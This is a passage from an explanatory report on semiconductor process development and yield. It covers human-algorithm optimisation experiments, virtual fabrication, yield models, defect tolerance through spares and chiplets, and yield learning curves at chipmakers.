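*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known of these experiments, a Lam Research contest between process engineers and algorithms. The task was to etch a deep, narrow hole in a film of silicon dioxide with a plasma, a gas of charged particles and reactive fragments. Players chose a recipe of 11 settings, such as pressure, power, gas flows and temperature. A physics-based simulator then returned a picture of the hole and six measurements, including its width at the top, how far its walls bulged and how much of the protective mask remained. To win, a player had to bring all six measurements within specification.

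Each recipe cost a notional $1,000 for the wafer and its measurement, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000 for running the machine. The player who reached the target at the lowest total cost won. Random guessing was very unlikely to work, since only 0.003 percent of 35,000 random recipes met the target.

Six engineers with doctorates took part, three with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one. They usually submitted four recipes at a time and changed only one or two settings in 95 percent of their choices. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones to make the same progress, and the best senior engineer reached the target for $105,000. All six improved quickly at first and then slowed down near the target, where correcting one measurement tended to worsen another.

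The algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, a method for problems in which every trial is expensive. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, which gives a prediction for each untried recipe and an estimate of how uncertain that prediction is. One of the three algorithms in the contest picked the recipe $x$ with the lowest value of

$$\mu(x) - \kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted distance from the target, $\sigma$ the uncertainty and $\kappa$ a number that controls how adventurous the search is. A recipe can score well because it looks good or because little is known about it. The other two algorithms used different statistical models and selection rules. None of the three had any prior knowledge of plasmas.

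Each algorithm started from 32 random recipes, then tried one recipe per batch, and Kanarik and colleagues repeated every search 100 times. The three algorithms beat the best engineer's cost in less than 1 percent, 2 percent and 11 percent of their searches, for a total of 13 out of 300. One search that the researchers allowed to continue did not meet the target until it had cost $739,000.

The researchers then let the best engineer start and an algorithm finish, which they call "human first, computer last". The engineer handed over the data collected so far and a narrower range for each setting. The researchers tested five handover points, A to E, along the engineer's path. At A, the earliest, the three algorithms still reached the target for less than the engineer working alone in only 20, 43 and 42 percent of attempts. All three did best at C, where the most successful algorithm reached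 the target for a median of $52,000, just under half of what the engineer had needed alone. Gottscho reports a success rate of 99 percent for that algorithm at C. Costs rose again when the handover came after C, because the engineer's extra experiments cost money without helping the algorithm much.

Part of the gain came from the narrower ranges. Within them, 0.27 percent of random recipes met the target, 90 times the share before narrowing, and random sampling would have had a 13 percent chance of reaching the target for less than the engineer spent. The engineer therefore contributed mainly by ruling out most of the possible recipes. The algorithm was better near the target, where it could adjust all 11 settings together.

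### Why half the cost need not mean half the time

The contest measured cost, which doesn't translate directly into development time. In an interview with Alsop (2023, *A hybrid approach optimises semiconductor process development*), Kanarik guessed that halving the cost might also halve the time, because the team would run proportionally fewer experiments. Whether this is right depends on what the team spends its time waiting for.

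A batch of four recipes cost $5,000, so if the best engineer always ran batches of four, $105,000 covered 21 batches, or 84 recipes. Suppose that in the joint effort the engineer spent $30,000 before handing over to the algorithm. That would cover six batches, or 24 recipes, and leave $22,000, enough for 11 single-recipe batches at $2,000 each.

| | Engineer alone | Engineer, then algorithm | Reduction |
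|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $105,000 | $52,000 | 50% |
| Recipes | 84 | 35 | 58% |
| Batches, one after another | 21 | 17 | 19% |

If the etching machine is the bottleneck and each recipe takes half a day, machine time falls from 42 days to under 18, and Kanarik's guess is about right. If each batch has to wait five days for microscope images, the waiting falls only from 105 days to 85. If the engineer handed over to the algorithm before spending about $17,000, the two together would need more batches than the engineer alone. An algorithm that tries one recipe at a time would be a poor choice when every batch spends twelve weeks in the factory. Versions of Bayesian optimisation that propose several recipes at once avoid much of this problem, although recipes in the same batch can't benefit from each other's results.

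The contest also left out most of what makes process development slow. It covered one step, while a complete process has hundreds. A recipe that etches a perfect hole may still damage the layer underneath or leave a residue that causes problems a month later. The researchers chose a simulator partly to avoid the variation between real wafers and machines. They found the best handover point only afterwards, although Kanarik told Alsop that a wide range of handover points would still have saved money. She said Lam was already using the method on real processes "with good results", but gave no figures.

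### Optimisation on real wafers

A later experiment used real production wafers. Laser dicing cuts a finished wafer into separate dies, and an expert usually spends two to four weeks finding good laser settings for a new product. Leeftink, Doll and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, used an algorithm to find the settings on an industrial machine made by ASMPT, where several of the researchers work. The algorithm had to choose 11 settings across three passes of the laser, the same number of settings as in the etching contest. The cuts had to be fast and clean and leave the dies strong, without cracks or chipped edges.

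Inspecting a cut under a microscope is quick, but measuring die strength requires breaking at least ten dies on each side. The algorithm therefore ran 117 iterations using only the microscope, until it had learned which settings gave clean cuts, and then 57 more with strength tests. A technician operated the equipment. The researchers compared the resulting settings with those that a process engineer had developed from the company's database.

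| Settings | Wafers per hour | Front strength (MPa) | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 3.70 | 496 | No, chips along half the cuts |
| Database, refined by an engineer | 3.01 | 443 | Yes |
| Best settings the algorithm tried | 2.81 | 496 | Yes |
| Settings the model predicted to be best | 3.25 | 475 | Yes |
| Settings the model predicted when told to favour speed | 3.34 | 488 | No, corner cracks in 16% |
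| Predicted best, refined by an engineer | 4.03 | 444 | Yes |

The algorithm's predicted best settings were 8 percent faster than the engineer's, and with an engineer's refinement the gain rose to 34 percent. The 34 percent overstates the algorithm's contribution, because it reflects both the three-week search and the expert's work. The model predicted that the speed-favouring settings would work, and only a test on a real wafer showed that they cracked the dies.

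The search took about three weeks, so it saved hardly any calendar time, but it freed the expert for other work and found a faster process. Conditions were also easier than in most process development. All 174 iterations together used only four wafers, and because dicing comes after all the other wafer steps, the researchers could see the results at once instead of waiting months for later steps.

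The best result in this experiment came when the computer went first and the human last, the reverse of the order that won the etching contest. Leeftink and colleagues had built some expertise into the search by having process experts decide how to weigh speed against strength and cut quality. Even so, there is no general rule yet about whether the human or the computer should start.

People may need less help from an algorithm when a process has fewer settings. *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* describes an automated search for the best way to grow films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor, by varying temperature, power, argon flow and oxygen flow. A person who then adjusted these four settings one at a time, without an optimiser, nearly matched the algorithm's best film after 58 runs. The person next refined temperature and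 oxygen flow together, following a rule the researchers had extracted from the algorithm's data. Such a rule may be useful beyond the experiment, since engineers can apply it to a new machine without repeating the whole search.

### Virtual fabrication

Virtual fabrication means simulating process steps on a computer to predict the structure they would leave on a wafer. It could reduce the number of learning cycles if engineers made some of their mistakes in the simulator instead of the factory. Gottscho compares the cost and speed of three ways to try an etching recipe.

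| Method | Cost per recipe | Time per recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Real etch in a laboratory | $1,000 | Half a day |
| Physics-based simulation | $0.11 | 8 minutes |
| Neural network trained on the simulations | $0.0000003 | 0.0013 seconds |

The neural network is about 370,000 times faster than the simulator, but training it required 240,533 simulations, at a cost of about $30,000. At eight minutes each, these would take more than three and a half years on one computer, or about two weeks on a hundred. The network also reproduces the simulator's errors, because it was trained without data from real wafers.

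Accuracy is therefore a tighter limit than speed. Kanarik and colleagues adjusted their simulator until it reproduced the general trends of real experiments, but Gottscho, in *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, says it is "not precisely predictive". It was good enough for comparing search strategies, but a recipe that meets the target in the simulator may miss it on a wafer. Networks trained to predict particular measurements also make errors. *EPreNet*, a paper about predicting etched shapes, cites one with an average error of just under 15 percent for etch bias, the difference in size between a printed pattern and the etched one. For a bias of 10 nanometres, that is an error of about 1.5 nanometres, which is large for a feature 15 nanometres wide.

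A rough simulator can still save a cycle if it reveals a gross error, such as a film too thick to fit into a trench. It can also point to a fault that another fault would otherwise hide, because engineers can simulate layer 60 before layer 10 works. It is less useful for faults that depend on chemistry nobody has measured, and a new device or material is likely to have many of those.

### Language models as experimenters

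The algorithms in the etching contest lost because they knew nothing about etching. A language model trained on the published literature on plasmas might know enough to do the early, rough tuning that required an experienced engineer in the contest. Kanarik and colleagues expected that building knowledge into the algorithms would let engineers hand over to them earlier. One run of their simulator takes less than ten minutes, so a contest between current AI models and process engineers would be easy to organise.

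Evidence from real wafers is harder to find. *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling*, a survey of AI methods for simulating devices and processes, lists an agent that combines GPT-4, a language model from 2023, with a conventional machine-learning method. The agent extracts the properties of organic transistors from data to guide their design. This speeds up analysis but doesn't show whether an agent can choose better experiments than an engineer. Models have improved enormously since GPT-4, and current ones can very likely suggest sensible experiments.

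Better models would still need new measurements. Kanarik told Alsop that every process differs in its layers or its machine, and that the same recipe would probably give a different result today than it did three years ago, because of unrecorded variables. Past data may cover a million recipes and still include almost nothing about the small region around a new target. An AI model with access to a factory's own records and machine sensors could find some of these hidden variables, which might considerably reduce the number of experiments. It would still have to test its explanations on wafers.

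### The EPIC centre

Equipment makers also hope to save cycles by changing who works together. On 12 October 2026 Applied Materials, the largest maker of chipmaking equipment, opened a research building in California called the EPIC Center, with TSMC, Intel, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron as founding partners. The company puts the investment at $5 billion, but Evertiq's *Applied Materials opens $5 billion EPIC Center in Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that spending will grow to that level only as customers' projects get under way.

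Applied Materials' *Accelerating AI innovation at the EPIC Center* compares the usual way of developing chip technology to a relay race. One organisation studies a material, another develops the equipment and a third fits the new step into a complete process, with a delay at each handover. At EPIC, chipmakers' engineers will work beside the engineers who build the equipment, so all three kinds of work can go on at once. In the model above, this could expose hidden faults earlier. A chipmaker's engineer may know immediately that a promising film won't survive a later heating step, which the equipment maker might otherwise learn only after shipping the machine.

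In February, Applied Materials (2026) said its EPIC centre would cut the time from research to commercial use "by several years". By October the company was citing as little as six years, instead of the usual 10 to 12 (Oreskovic, 2026, *The AI boom is sending Silicon Valley back to the future*). This target is the basis for describing EPIC as twice as fast. To see how ambitious it is, suppose the old route has three stages of three and a half years each, one after another. To finish in six years without shortening any stage, each would have to start 15 months after the one before it, rather than 42. Engineers would be designing machines for materials that might still change, and would have to redo some of that work.

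Applied Materials has commercial reasons to be optimistic, since the centre lets it see early what its customers will want to buy. Its prediction may still be right, but a project started when the centre opened would not reach six years until late 2032. Shorter learning cycles should be visible much sooner, and the company could publish how many cycles its first projects took and how long each one lasted.

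## How defects determine the share of working chips

A learning cycle succeeds if it increases the share of dies that work. That share depends on the size of the die as well as on the process, so a process that is nearly ready for small chips may still produce very few working large ones. The examples below use a die of 1 square centimetre and one of 8 square centimetres, about the size of a large AI processor.

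In yield models, a defect is any flaw that stops a circuit from working, such as a dust particle, a scratch or a pinhole in an insulating film. The models leave out wafers that break or are processed with the wrong recipe, which factories count separately.

### The Poisson model

Suppose $n$ defects land at random on a wafer of area $A_w$. The chance that any one of them misses a particular die of area $A$ is $1 - A/A_w$. The die works only if all $n$ miss it, so

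$$Y = \left(1 - \frac{A}{A_w}\right)^n \approx e^{-A D_0}, \qquad D_0 = \frac{n}{A_w}$$

The approximation is good when the die is much smaller than the wafer. $D_0$ is the defect density, so a die of area $A$ has $A D_0$ defects on average.

At a density of 0.5 defects per square centimetre, the large die has four defects on average and a yield of 1.8 percent, while the small die yields 60.7 percent. If engineers reduce the density to 0.1, the small die's yield rises by half, to 90.5 percent, and the large die's rises 25-fold, to 44.9 percent.

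Leachman (2014), in *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, points out a convenient property of this model. If each layer adds its own defects, the densities add up and the yields multiply:

$$e^{-A(D_1 + D_2 + \dots + D_n)} = e^{-A D_1} \times e^{-A D_2} \times \dots \times e^{-A D_n}$$

If 70 layers contribute equally to a total density of 0.1 fatal defects per square centimetre, each adds about one fatal defect to an entire 300 mm wafer. Each layer on its own would leave 98.9 percent of the large dies working, but all 70 together leave only 44.9 percent. One further layer with a density of 0.1 would cut that to 20.2 percent, so a single bad layer can more than halve the yield of an otherwise good process.

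### Why clustering raises yield

Real defects tend to cluster, for instance where a machine has shed a burst of particles. Clustering leaves more dies untouched because some defects land on dies that have already failed. In an extreme case, if the average density is 0.5 but all the defects fall on one half of the wafer, almost no large die works on that half and every die works on the other. Yield is then 50 percent, instead of the 1.8 percent expected if the defects were spread randomly.

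In 1964 B. T. Murphy of Bell Labs proposed treating the density $D$ as something that varies from place to place, and averaging the Poisson yield over its distribution $f(D)$:

$$Y = \int_0^\infty e^{-AD} f(D)\, dD$$

If $f$ is a triangle that runs from zero to $2D_0$ and peaks at $D_0$, the result is Murphy's model:

$$Y = \left(\frac{1 - e^{-A D_0}}{A D_0}\right)^2$$

If $f$ is a gamma distribution, a flexible family of lopsided curves, the result is the negative binomial model:

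$$Y = \left(1 + \frac{A D_0}{\alpha}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

A small clustering parameter $\alpha$ means strong clustering. The following table uses $\alpha = 2$.

| Die area | $D_0$ per cm² | Poisson | Murphy | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cm² | 0.5 | 1.8% | 6.0% | 11.1% |
| 8 cm² | 0.1 | 44.9% | 47.4% | 51.0% |
| 1 cm² | 0.5 | 60.7% | 61.9% | 64.0% |
| 1 cm² | 0.1 | 90.5% | 90.6% | 90.7% |

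The choice of yield model hardly matters for small dies, but for a large die on an immature process it changes the predicted yield sixfold. The chip industry's roadmap, ITRS's *Yield Enhancement* (2005), changed the clustering parameter $\alpha$ from 5 back to 2 because 2 described most factories better. Clustering still affects the yield of large dies at $\alpha = 5$, although according to *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* it disappears once $\alpha$ exceeds 4 or 5. With $\alpha = 5$ and 0.5 defects per square centimetre, the 8 square centimetre die yields 5.3 percent, almost three times the Poisson figure.

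The models also give different defect densities for the same measured yield. If 11.1 percent of the large dies work, the negative binomial model gives a density of 0.5 and the Poisson model gives 0.27. A published defect density is therefore hard to interpret unless the company says which model it used.

### Systematic defects and parametric losses

Systematic defects are faults that recur in the same place, unlike those caused by dust, which can land anywhere. A particular pattern may print badly every time, or a film may always be too thin near the wafer's edge. Semiconductor Engineering's *Systematic Yield Issues Now Top Priority At Advanced Nodes* describes one that GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, found on its 14 nm process. Two contacts in a standard circuit block were so close together that they sometimes touched, which ruined more than 5 percent of dies near the wafer's edge.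 The engineers widened the printed gap by changing the correction applied to the mask pattern.

A die can also fail without any defect. Transistors vary slightly across a wafer, and some dies turn out too slow or leak too much current to meet their specification, which is called parametric loss. Suppose the speeds of a batch are normally distributed, with an average of 3.2 GHz and a standard deviation of 0.1 GHz. If the product must run at 3.1 GHz, about 16 percent of the dies are too slow, but if it must run at 3.0 GHz, only about 2 percent are. The company can recover most of this loss by selling the slow dies as a lower-speed product.

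The roadmap combines the losses by multiplication:

$$Y = Y_S \times Y_R$$

where $Y_R$ is the yield that random defects alone would allow and $Y_S$ the yield that systematic losses alone would allow. For processors in volume production, ITRS assumed 90 percent for $Y_S$ and 83 percent for $Y_R$, or 75 percent overall.

Engineers can estimate random defect density and systematic yield from a map of good and bad dies. Suppose 54 percent of 1 square centimetre dies work. If every failure were random, both dies would work in only 29 percent of neighbouring pairs. If both actually work in 49 percent of pairs, most failures must affect neighbours together. Treating each pair as a single die of 2 square centimetres gives a second point on the yield curve. The two points fit a density of 0.1 random defects per square centimetre and a systematic yield of 60 percent. Leachman cautions that this method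 only separates losses that grow with die area from losses that don't, so it counts some edge losses as random.

In 2002 and 2003 Leachman and Neil Berglund surveyed factories at five companies and found that systematic losses were the main problem in both the development and the yield ramp of a new process. Transistor faults were the first to show, and they hid wiring faults that had been there from the start. Even among products already being sold, systematic losses made up the larger part of yield loss for eight of the eleven devices in Leachman's table. His definition of systematic losses is broad and includes occasional bursts of contamination.

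Systematic defects seem to have become a bigger problem since then. *Fast detection of manufacturing systematic design pattern failures causing device yield loss* (Le Denmat, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) reports that they have significantly affected yield at every new node from 45 nm onwards. Andrzej Strojwas, chief technology officer of PDF Solutions, told Semiconductor Engineering that factories used to remove most systematic defects before volume production, but that these defects now persist into early production. His company sells yield-analysis software, so it benefits from concern about them.

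Better analysis should help most with systematic defects, because they leave a pattern in time or position that engineers can trace to a cause. Reducing random defects requires cleaner machines and processes. The survey also suggests that engineers had overlooked some systematic losses because inspection machines find particles more easily than subtle shape faults. "We work on the problems that we can see," one participant said. EUV lithography adds random printing errors, which no adjustment of the machines can remove, according to a post on SemiWiki. These errors behave like random defects in the yield formula, but a cleaner factory would not prevent them.

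### Spare parts on the chip

Designers can lower the yield a product needs by making some of its defects harmless. Memory chips contain spare rows and columns of cells, and if a test finds a bad row, the chip uses a spare instead. The circuits around the memory array have no such spares, so they have to be free of fatal defects. In the roadmap's model of a memory chip, these circuits take up 37 percent of the area.

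If a share $f$ of the die has to be perfect and the rest always has enough spares, the Poisson yield becomes

$$Y \approx e^{-f A D_0}$$

For the 8 square centimetre die, this gives the following yields.

| Share of the die that has to be perfect | $D_0$ = 0.5 | $D_0$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.8% | 44.9% |
| 50% | 13.5% | 67.0% |
| 10% | 67.0% | 92.3% |

A design with spares for 90 percent of its area can tolerate ten times the defect density for the same yield. How much time this saves depends on how fast defect density is falling.

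Large AI processors already use this method. The die in the H100, a graphics processor described by NVIDIA (2022), measures 8.14 square centimetres and has 144 compute units. One version uses 132 of them and another uses 114, so NVIDIA can sell dies with quite different numbers of faulty units. Both versions also leave part of the cache, the chip's fast local memory, unused.

Cerebras, an American chip company, makes a single processor from almost a whole wafer. Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025) gives 0.1 defects per square centimetre as the reported figure for TSMC's 5 nm process. At that density, the chip has 46 defects on average, and without spares only about one chip in $10^{20}$ would work. But the chip has 970,000 cores and needs only 900,000, and its wiring can route signals around the bad ones. Each defect disables about 0.05 square millimetres of the chip, compared with roughly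 6 on an H100. Forty-six scattered defects would use up only 46 of the 70,000 spare cores, so the company presumably keeps the rest for clusters of defects and other problems. It acknowledges that a large enough cluster can still ruin the chip.

Setting aside spares leaves 8 percent of the compute units in the larger H100 version and 7 percent of the cores on Cerebras's chip unused. Spares also do little against systematic defects, because a contact that fails in every compute unit fails in the spare units too.

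### Several small dies in one package

A company can also split a large chip into small dies, often called chiplets, and join them in one package. This increases the number of working chips per wafer if the company tests the dies first and discards the bad ones. If it joined eight untested dies of 1 square centimetre each, the chance that all eight work would be $0.607^8$, or 1.8 percent, at a density of 0.5 defects per square centimetre, the same as for one large die. A 300 mm wafer holds 72 dies the size of an H100, of which about one would work at that density. The same wafer holds roughly 640 small dies, of which about 388 would work, enough for 48 packages.

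AMD split its first EPYC server processor into four dies. Their combined area was 852 square millimetres, about 10 percent more than a single large die would have needed, according to AMD's designers, quoted in The Next Platform. Loh and Swaminathan, in *The Next Era for Chiplet Innovation*, put the cost saving at about 40 percent. The Poisson model gives a similar result. At a density of 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the four small dies need 37 percent less silicon per working processor than one large die, even with the extra area.

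When a chip is split into several dies, signals between the dies travel more slowly, use more power and have less bandwidth than signals within a die. Assembly can also fail. If each of eight dies has a 99 percent chance of bonding correctly, about 8 percent of packages fail, and each failure can waste seven or eight good dies. In hybrid bonding, which fuses the surfaces of two dies directly, particles between the surfaces cause failures. *YAP+* (2025) calculates that reducing particle density tenfold, to 0.01 per square centimetre, would bring the yield, counting only these defects, to about 99 percent.

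Tests can also pass bad dies, an effect that *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) includes in its cost model. Suppose a test misses 2 percent of bad dies. At a defect density of 0.5, about 10 percent of eight-die packages would contain a bad die, compared with 2 percent at a density of 0.1. Small dies make an immature process usable, but they also require better tests.

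### Computers that work with faulty parts

A new device may have far more defects than silicon transistors do. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so at a density of 0.1 defects per square centimetre it has about one defect per 100 billion transistors. *A Defect-Tolerant Computer Architecture* (Heath, Kuekes and colleagues, 1998) describes Teramac, a Hewlett-Packard computer that ran with 3 percent of its parts defective. Hewlett-Packard built it from 864 reconfigurable chips, most of which the foundry would normally have thrown away. A test program located about 220,000 defects, and the software arranged each computation to avoid them. For some tasks Teramac was 100 times faster than a high-end workstation.

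It needed much more wiring than usual to provide alternative routes, and each configuration used only 70 to 90 percent of the working parts. About 7 percent of each chip's area, including the wires that carry the clock signal, also had to be free of defects. By the formula above, an 8 square centimetre chip with 7 percent of its area this sensitive could reach a yield of 45 percent at 1.4 defects per square centimetre, 14 times the density an ordinary design could tolerate for the same yield.

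Training might let analog computing chips tolerate faults. Some of these chips store each weight of a neural network in a memristor, a device that keeps the electrical resistance it is set to. A stuck memristor makes one weight wrong, but training can adjust the others to compensate. In *Hardware-Adaptive and Superlinear-Capacity Memristor-based Associative Memory*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2025) mapped the stuck devices on their chip and trained a pattern-recalling network around them. With half the devices stuck, a network of 400 neurons could store 115 patterns, compared with 35 for the best earlier method. This result presumably comes from simulation, because the network is larger than the 64-by-64 arrays they built.

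Harder tasks tolerate fewer faults. *STAR* (2026) reports that a network sorting images into 100 categories reached 66 percent accuracy without faults, but only 52 to 63 percent when 8 to 12 percent of its devices were faulty, even after training designed to restore accuracy. In *Guidance and Control Neural Network Acceleration using Memristors* (2025), a network with more than 10 percent of its devices stuck did no better than an untrained one, although retraining recovered most of the loss when 10 percent were stuck.

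Designers can also store each weight as the difference between the values of two memristors. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026), a design study, estimates that this squares the fault rate, turning 1 percent into 0.01 percent. That looks optimistic, because if the memristor that supplies positive values is stuck at zero, the pair can't store a positive weight even if the other one works.

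A fault-tolerant analog chip could therefore probably ship with a much higher defect density in its memristor array. But the array needs amplifiers, converters and drivers around it, which are ordinary circuits with few spares. He and colleagues had a foundry make these on an established 180 nm process and added the memristors afterwards. The maker also gives up some accuracy and the convenience of identical chips. Each chip needs its own fault map and perhaps its own training, which could be expensive for a large model. Devices that fail after training may require retraining.

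### How many dies it takes to find a rare defect

Before engineers can fix a defect or design around it, they have to see it. If it strikes one die in $n$ at random, the chance that $m$ dies include no example is about $e^{-m/n}$. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, this must be 5 percent:

$$e^{-m/n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = n \ln 20 \approx 3n$$

This is where the earlier figure of 3,000 chips for a one-in-a-thousand failure comes from. At 72 large dies per wafer, 3,000 chips require 42 wafers, or about two lots. A defect that affects one die in 10,000 requires 17 lots.

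Low yield makes it much harder to find a rare defect if the defect only shows up on dies that otherwise work. At a yield of 44.9 percent, it takes 93 wafers to get 3,000 working dies. At 1.8 percent, it takes almost 2,300 wafers, or about 91 lots, which few development programmes could afford. Engineers would have to fix the common defects first and look for the rare one in a later learning cycle.

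Clustering also increases the number of dies needed. If a defect's frequency varies between lots as much as a clustering parameter of 2 implies, and all the dies come from one lot, engineers need about $7n$ dies instead of $3n$. Taking dies from many lots brings the number back towards $3n$.

If a factory has enough capacity, it can run those lots in parallel, so a large sample adds expense but little delay. Good analysis can reduce the sample needed by identifying a likely fault in advance. If engineers think a certain pair of contacts might touch, they can put 1,000 copies of the pair on each test die. A fault that affects one copy in a million would then appear on about one die in 1,000, and 3,000 dies would be enough to find it, instead of the three million needed with one copy per die.

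## How yield rises over time, and what machine learning adds

Once engineers have enough dies to see a defect, they still have to find its cause, change the process and show that the change worked. Yield rises as a factory repeats this loop many times, usually for several defects at once. How fast it rises depends on how long each loop takes and how often the diagnosis is right.

### Removing one defect

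Suppose layer 40 of a 70-layer chip contains the contacts between the transistors and the wiring, and a residue blocks some of them. The factory might first notice the problem during inspection, when a machine scans a few wafers, compares neighbouring dies and lists the places where they differ. Faster scans miss smaller defects. The 2003 ITRS roadmap set target scanning speeds of 300 square centimetres an hour for process research, 1,200 for the yield ramp and 3,000 for volume production. It allowed the smallest detectable defect to be twice as large at the highest speed as at the lowest. At these speeds, scanning a whole 300 mm wafer takes 2.4 hours in research, 35 minutes during the ramp and 14 minutes in volume production.

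An electron microscope then returns to the listed places and takes a closer picture of each. Software or an engineer sorts the pictures by type, such as particle, scratch or residue. At the roadmap's target of 720 defects an hour, imaging 200 places takes about 17 minutes.

Inspection can miss residue at the bottom of a deep, narrow hole. The defect then shows up only in an electrical test, on test structures after the first wiring layer or on the finished wafer. The test shows that a circuit has failed but not exactly where. Engineers can locate the fault by scanning the area with an electron beam, which makes disconnected contacts look brighter or darker than their neighbours. A technician then cuts a thin slice through the suspect contact and examines it under a more powerful microscope.

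The slice shows the residue but not its source. To find the source, engineers compare the histories of good and bad lots. They might find that most of the bad lots went through the same etching chamber soon after it was cleaned. They then change the cleaning procedure, run new wafers and test them. In the following table, the first two times come from the roadmap's targets, and the others are rough estimates for a chip with a 120-day cycle time.

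| Step | Typical time | Needs new wafers? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 35 minutes per wafer during the ramp | No |
| Review and classification | 17 minutes for 200 places | No |
| Electrical test | Up to a day, once the wafer gets there | No |
| Fault location | 1 to 3 days | No |
| Physical analysis | 2 to 5 days | No |
| Finding the cause | Days to weeks | Sometimes, to choose between explanations |
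| Fix | A day or two for a recipe, weeks for a new mask | No |
| Confirmation | 50 to 120 days | Yes |

Suppose the fault first appears in the final test, and the team needs one day for the test, two to locate the fault, four for physical analysis, ten to find the cause and two for the fix, a total of 19 days. If the factory held back some wafers after layer 39, adding their remaining 31 layers to confirm the fix takes another 53 days, so the whole loop takes 72. If it has to start new wafers, the loop takes 139 days. Finding the cause instantly would save ten days, which is 14 percent of the shorter loop and 7 percent of the longer one.

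A wrong diagnosis delays the fix more than a slow one, because the team has to repeat the loop. If 60 percent of diagnoses are right, removing the defect takes 1.67 loops on average, or 120 days with the shorter loop. If 90 percent are right, it takes 80 days, which saves 40. Making the search instant while keeping the success rate at 60 percent would save only 17 days.

Tracing faults has also become harder. The roadmap measured this difficulty by multiplying the number of transistors per square centimetre by the number of process steps, which gave 31 billion for 2003. An H100 has almost 10 billion transistors per square centimetre, so with 1,400 steps the result would be about 14 trillion, more than 400 times as high. The roadmap's goal was to keep the time for finding and fixing a fault at about one cycle time despite this growth. Much of the progress in analysis software since then may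 only have stopped that time from increasing.

### Yield learning curves

A learning curve describes how yield or defect density changes as a factory gains experience. One kind of model measures experience by elapsed time $t$:

$$D(t) = D_\infty + (D_{\text{start}} - D_\infty)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

Here $D_\infty$ is the defect density of the mature process and $\tau$ sets the pace of improvement. The traditional alternative uses cumulative output $Q$, the number of wafers made so far:

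$$D(Q) = D_1 Q^{-b}$$

With $b = 0.3$, every doubling of cumulative output lowers the defect density by 19 percent.

The two models differ on whether a company can learn faster by making more wafers. If the company starts twice as many wafers from the first day, the output model predicts that it will reach each defect density in half the time, while the time model predicts no gain. Data from a single factory with constant output can't show which model is right, because cumulative output then grows in proportion to time.

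The production rate can also have its own effect on how fast yield rises. A factory that makes more wafers per month collects more data, but longer queues delay the results. *Yield learning curve models in semiconductor manufacturing* (Tirkel, 2013) proposes curves that combine elapsed time, cumulative output and production rate.

Tirkel also calculates total yield by multiplying the yields of individual steps, each with its own exponential learning curve. The result is an S-shaped curve, which he finds closer to practice. To see why the curve takes this shape, suppose each of 70 layers initially ruins 5 percent of dies, and engineers halve that loss every six months.

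| Months | Loss per layer | Total yield | Gain over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2.8% | |
| 6 | 2.5% | 17.0% | 14 points |
| 12 | 1.25% | 41.5% | 24 points |
| 18 | 0.63% | 64.5% | 23 points |
| 24 | 0.31% | 80.3% | 16 points |
| 30 | 0.16% | 89.6% | 9 points |

Even when engineers improve every layer at a steady pace, total yield rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. A company that reports large monthly gains may therefore just be in the fast middle phase.

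Cycle time limits how fast yield can rise, as the roadmap's planning figures show. The target was to raise yield from 30 to 80 percent in a year. With 29 mask layers at 1.5 days each, a wafer took 43.5 days to process. That allowed 8.4 learning cycles a year, so yield had to rise six percentage points in each. The roadmap also assumed that every new source of defects would use up one cycle. Four new sources in a year would leave 4.4 cycles, and yield would then have to rise more than 11 points in each.

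These assumptions no longer work for an advanced chip. A 120-day cycle time allows three cycles a year, and fixing four new sources of defects one after another would take 480 days. To finish the ramp in a year, a factory has to investigate several of them at once, learn from unfinished wafers, use hot lots or begin with a better process. Shorter cycles would help too, which is much of the argument for the Rapidus plan.

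Yield learning also differs between companies. A maker of a few high-volume chips can study the same product for years. ITRS pointed out that a foundry may make some designs in such small numbers that one lot supplies all the chips the customer needs. The foundry then has to learn from all its products together, and a correct first design may matter more than high yield.

### Learning from engineering rather than volume

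Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that the learning curve was the product of deliberate work to improve yield and reduce costs, whereas many earlier studies had treated learning as a by-product of making more units. They analysed how manufacturing yield changed as chip factories introduced new processes, and examined where and with what equipment companies had developed those processes.

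Some of what engineers learned applied only where they had developed the process, so the company lost some of that knowledge when it moved the process to a manufacturing site. Companies introduced new processes more successfully if they had dedicated development facilities, located development close to manufacturing, and used the same equipment for both. Introducing new processes also slowed learning on existing ones, because engineers had to leave other work to debug the new ones.

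AI could help most with the shortage of engineers. If a factory has enough analysis for both the new process and the old ones, it doesn't have to neglect either. The finding also suggests that a factory with data it hasn't fully analysed could learn faster without making more wafers. Once its engineers or AI systems have learned what they can from the existing wafers, more analysis adds little until new wafers arrive.

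The loss of knowledge when a process moves between factories is harder to prevent. An AI system trained to predict defects at one factory may do worse at another whose machines differ slightly. But it could preserve details that people forget to pass on, such as why an engineer changed a setting two years earlier. The 1998 results predate today's automated factories by decades, so the size of the effect may have changed. The question still matters because TSMC and Samsung are now starting advanced production in the United States, far from their main development sites in Asia.

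### Yield ramps at TSMC, Intel and Samsung

N2, TSMC's 2 nm process, entered volume production in late 2025. TSMC's annual report describes "excellent progress" in N2's yield that year but gives no figure. According to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), N2 brought in 3 percent of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 30 percent for the 3 nm process. TSMC expected a steep increase in the second half of the year, which would temporarily lower its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points. Volume production therefore began at least half a year before N2 contributed much to sales.

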